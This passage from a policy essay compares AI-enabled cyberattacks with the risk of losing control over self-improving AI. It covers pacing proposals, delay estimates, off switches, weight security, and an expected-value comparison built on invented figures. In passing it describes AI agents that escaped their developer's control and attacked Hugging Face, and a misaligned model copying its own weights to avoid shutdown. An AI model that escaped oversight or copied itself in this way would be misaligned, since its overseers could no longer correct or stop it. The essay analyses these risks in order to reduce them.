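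The plan targets both dangers. Amodei gives two reasons for it: AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He argues that an extra year or two would be useful now because researchers can study these problems in real systems.

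On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models. The law would also make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, which happens without human involvement or understanding.

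Anthropic has started with an experimental 14-day wait. It also delayed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much extra time these measures would provide. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

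| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every new AI model. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A waiting period is more effective because researchers can't use the newest model in their work until it ends, though they can still use the previous one.

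Lifland considers the waiting period promising but too short. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, where he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. If, as Häggström supposes, a runaway loop takes six more generations of models to reach its most dangerous stage, waiting 14 days each time would add at most 84 days.

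A slowdown would delay better hacking models as well as self-improving AI, because the same research produces both. But it would not affect models people have already downloaded. A criminal with last year's open-weight model could keep improving the program around it while Anthropic waited.

### Plans for AI hackers in many hands

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats runaway AI research and the spread of dangerous AI to criminals and terrorists as separate problems. Runaway research requires enormous data centres, so only a few states and companies could attempt it. The paper proposes deterrence, in which a country racing for superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A hacking model could end up with thousands of people, and deterrence works poorly against attackers nobody can identify. To prevent such attacks, the paper recommends tracking advanced chips, protecting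 model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and building in safeguards against misuse.

The distinction is useful, but the remedies can conflict. Governments that rely on deterrence have a reason to build better AI hacking tools, because hacking a rival's data centre is one way to sabotage its AI project. Those tools could then leak or escape, as Dubber and Lazar fear.

Giving defenders strong models early is meant to reduce the harm from models capable of hacking, which will spread anyway. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before advanced hacking tools become widely available. It also wants governments to require AI developers and the companies that host models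 to secure their systems.

With the PHP flaws, early access gave the developers time to prepare a fix, but many owners could not install it quickly. OpenAI acknowledges in its proposals that maintenance and recovery are underfunded. For a small water company, this may be a bigger problem than a lack of AI.

Spare parts would help with any kind of attack, and so would manual controls like those that shortened Ukraine's 2015 power cut. A pump that someone can start with a lever will work regardless of who wrote the malware, and it is also useful after a storm. But companies have to pay for equipment they may never use and train people who rarely practise. These measures would also do little against an AI that took control by persuading people, or by running so much of the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

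An off switch is useful in fewer cases. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the controls that OpenAI published on November 18. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online. Staff can also make a research model stop producing output within 35 seconds. If somebody had noticed the Hugging Face attack on the first day, this switch might have ended it then, but it would not stop a worm that carried its own model to other people's computers.

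### Why coming first does not settle priorities

A later danger may deserve more effort than the one that arrives first. The calculation below uses invented figures to compare two risks by the expected number of deaths, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

Suppose there is a 6% risk of a cyberattack that kills a million people, and that better defences would cut the risk by a fifth:

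0.06 × 1,000,000 × 1/5 = 12,000 expected lives saved

Suppose there is also a 1% risk that people lose control of a self-improving AI and all eight billion die. A research programme with the same budget would cut this risk by only a thousandth:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 80,000 expected lives saved

The research programme saves more lives, even though the cyberattack is six times as likely and the defences are 200 times as effective at reducing their own risk. But if the programme cut the risk by only a ten-thousandth, the answer would reverse:

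0.01 × 8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 8,000 expected lives saved

The two options break even when the programme cuts its risk by about one part in 6,700. No experiment can tell whether a research programme is above or below that threshold, because researchers can't rerun the development of superintelligence thousands of times to see how often it goes wrong. They can, however, test a new defence against a worm by releasing the worm in a test network.

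Uncertainty could favour either option, though. If a reduction of a thousandth and one of a ten-thousandth were equally likely, the programme would save 44,000 lives on average, more than the 12,000 for the cyber defences. If it had a 10% chance of achieving a thousandth and otherwise achieved nothing, the average would be 8,000. The programme could also increase the risk, for example by slowing a careful company while a careless one caught up.

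The calculation counts only people alive today. Someone who also counts the generations that would never exist after extinction would give the second risk far more weight. The calculation also assumes that the two risks are separate, but a cyberattack that killed a million people could change how governments handled self-improving AI.

How soon a danger might arrive affects when preparation has to start. If a power company needs two years to buy spare transformers, and an attack might come in two years, it has to order them now. But research on controlling superintelligent AI may take far longer, and a danger ten years away that takes ten years to prepare for is just as urgent as one that is two years away and takes two.

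### Which dangers deserve the effort

Robert Lee of Dragos wants people to concentrate on attacks that are already happening. Defenders can see whether their measures work and change them if they don't, which is an advantage over planning for a system that nobody has built. Better backups also help against ordinary criminals, even if an AI catastrophe never happens. If the July attack is a guide, learning to contain today's agents is good practice for containing more capable ones.

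This approach can leave the worst risks to people with the least money. Companies already have a financial reason to prevent cyberattacks, although Maersk's experience shows that they don't always act on it. Any one company has much less reason to prevent human extinction than humanity does, because it would bear only a small part of the harm. Courts can make a company pay for a disrupted port, but no one would be alive to sue after an extinction. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore agrees with Amodei that the law should keep AI companies liable for harm they cause, but that liability alone is not enough.

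Lifland and Häggström want to keep the focus on loss of control because people can recover from even a terrible blackout, but may get no second chance with a superintelligent AI that has the wrong goals. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Pachocki, whose company has the most to lose from a slowdown if its rivals keep going, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

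The size of the harm makes this a strong case for attending to loss of control, but nobody knows which current work would prevent it. A focus on loss of control also does not mean ignoring cyberattacks, because OpenAI's agents were already out of their developer's control when they attacked Hugging Face.

Some measures help with both dangers, so choosing them does not depend on guessing at probabilities. The best example is protecting model weights. A criminal could use a strong model's stolen weights for expert hacking, and a rival laboratory could use them to do research around the clock. If a misaligned model copied its own weights to an outside computer, its developer could no longer shut it down. Stronger security, fewer people with access and limits on how much data can leave a data centre would make both theft and self-copying harder. Anthropic is using part of its six-week delay to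 protect the weights of its next model, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Protecting weights can't help with models whose weights are published, such as the one the Toronto worm used. Embedded evaluators also help with both dangers, because the same people can check whether a company isolates its hacking tests and how much of its research it hands over to AI.

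In other cases, a policy that reduces one danger makes the other worse. Giving hundreds of security companies early access to a model helps them fix flaws but gives thieves more ways to steal it. Delaying a model slows AI research but keeps a useful tool from defenders. Amodei's waiting period could ease the second conflict. Anthropic has promised not to use a new model to improve future models for 14 days, but it could still use the model to look for flaws in hospital software during that time.

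### Whether an early disaster would help

The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but AI companies responded to it within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed several safety practices after the attack and after finding that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI limited what its research systems could reach and later published its rules for training models offline. Amodei cited the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, although it had happened at a rival company.

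This is good evidence that a small incident can improve preparation, at least when its cause is clear. The investigators of the July attack could read the agents' transcripts. After an attack by a criminal with a downloaded model, there might be no transcripts and no company to question. Governments would then have to act before they knew what had gone wrong. The response to the July attack also focused mostly on keeping AI inside laboratories, and did not provide any town with a spare power transformer.

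A large disaster might lead to laws that make the next one more likely. For example, a government could require AI models to refuse any request involving malware. This would hurt defenders like Hugging Face, whose requests commercial models had already refused in July, but not attackers. If a government blamed an enemy state, it might instead fund faster development of military AI with less testing. A government might also ban new open-weight models, which would slow their improvement but would not remove the copies already on people's computers.

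Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, makes a related argument for preparing early. If countries wait for a crisis before working out how to slow AI development, they may fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Ways to count chips, inspect data centres and check a rival's promises take years to develop, so governments couldn't produce them quickly in a crisis. AI companies' private planning for the aftermath of a disaster would be more useful if it covered this work as well as the politics.

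Nobody should hope for a disaster as a warning. On the invented figures above, a disaster that killed a million people would save more lives than it took only if it cut the 1% risk of extinction by more than one-eightieth, and it might increase the risk instead. A government can learn some of the same lessons by disconnecting a city's water company from its computers for a weekend, after warning the staff, and seeing whether they can keep the pumps running.
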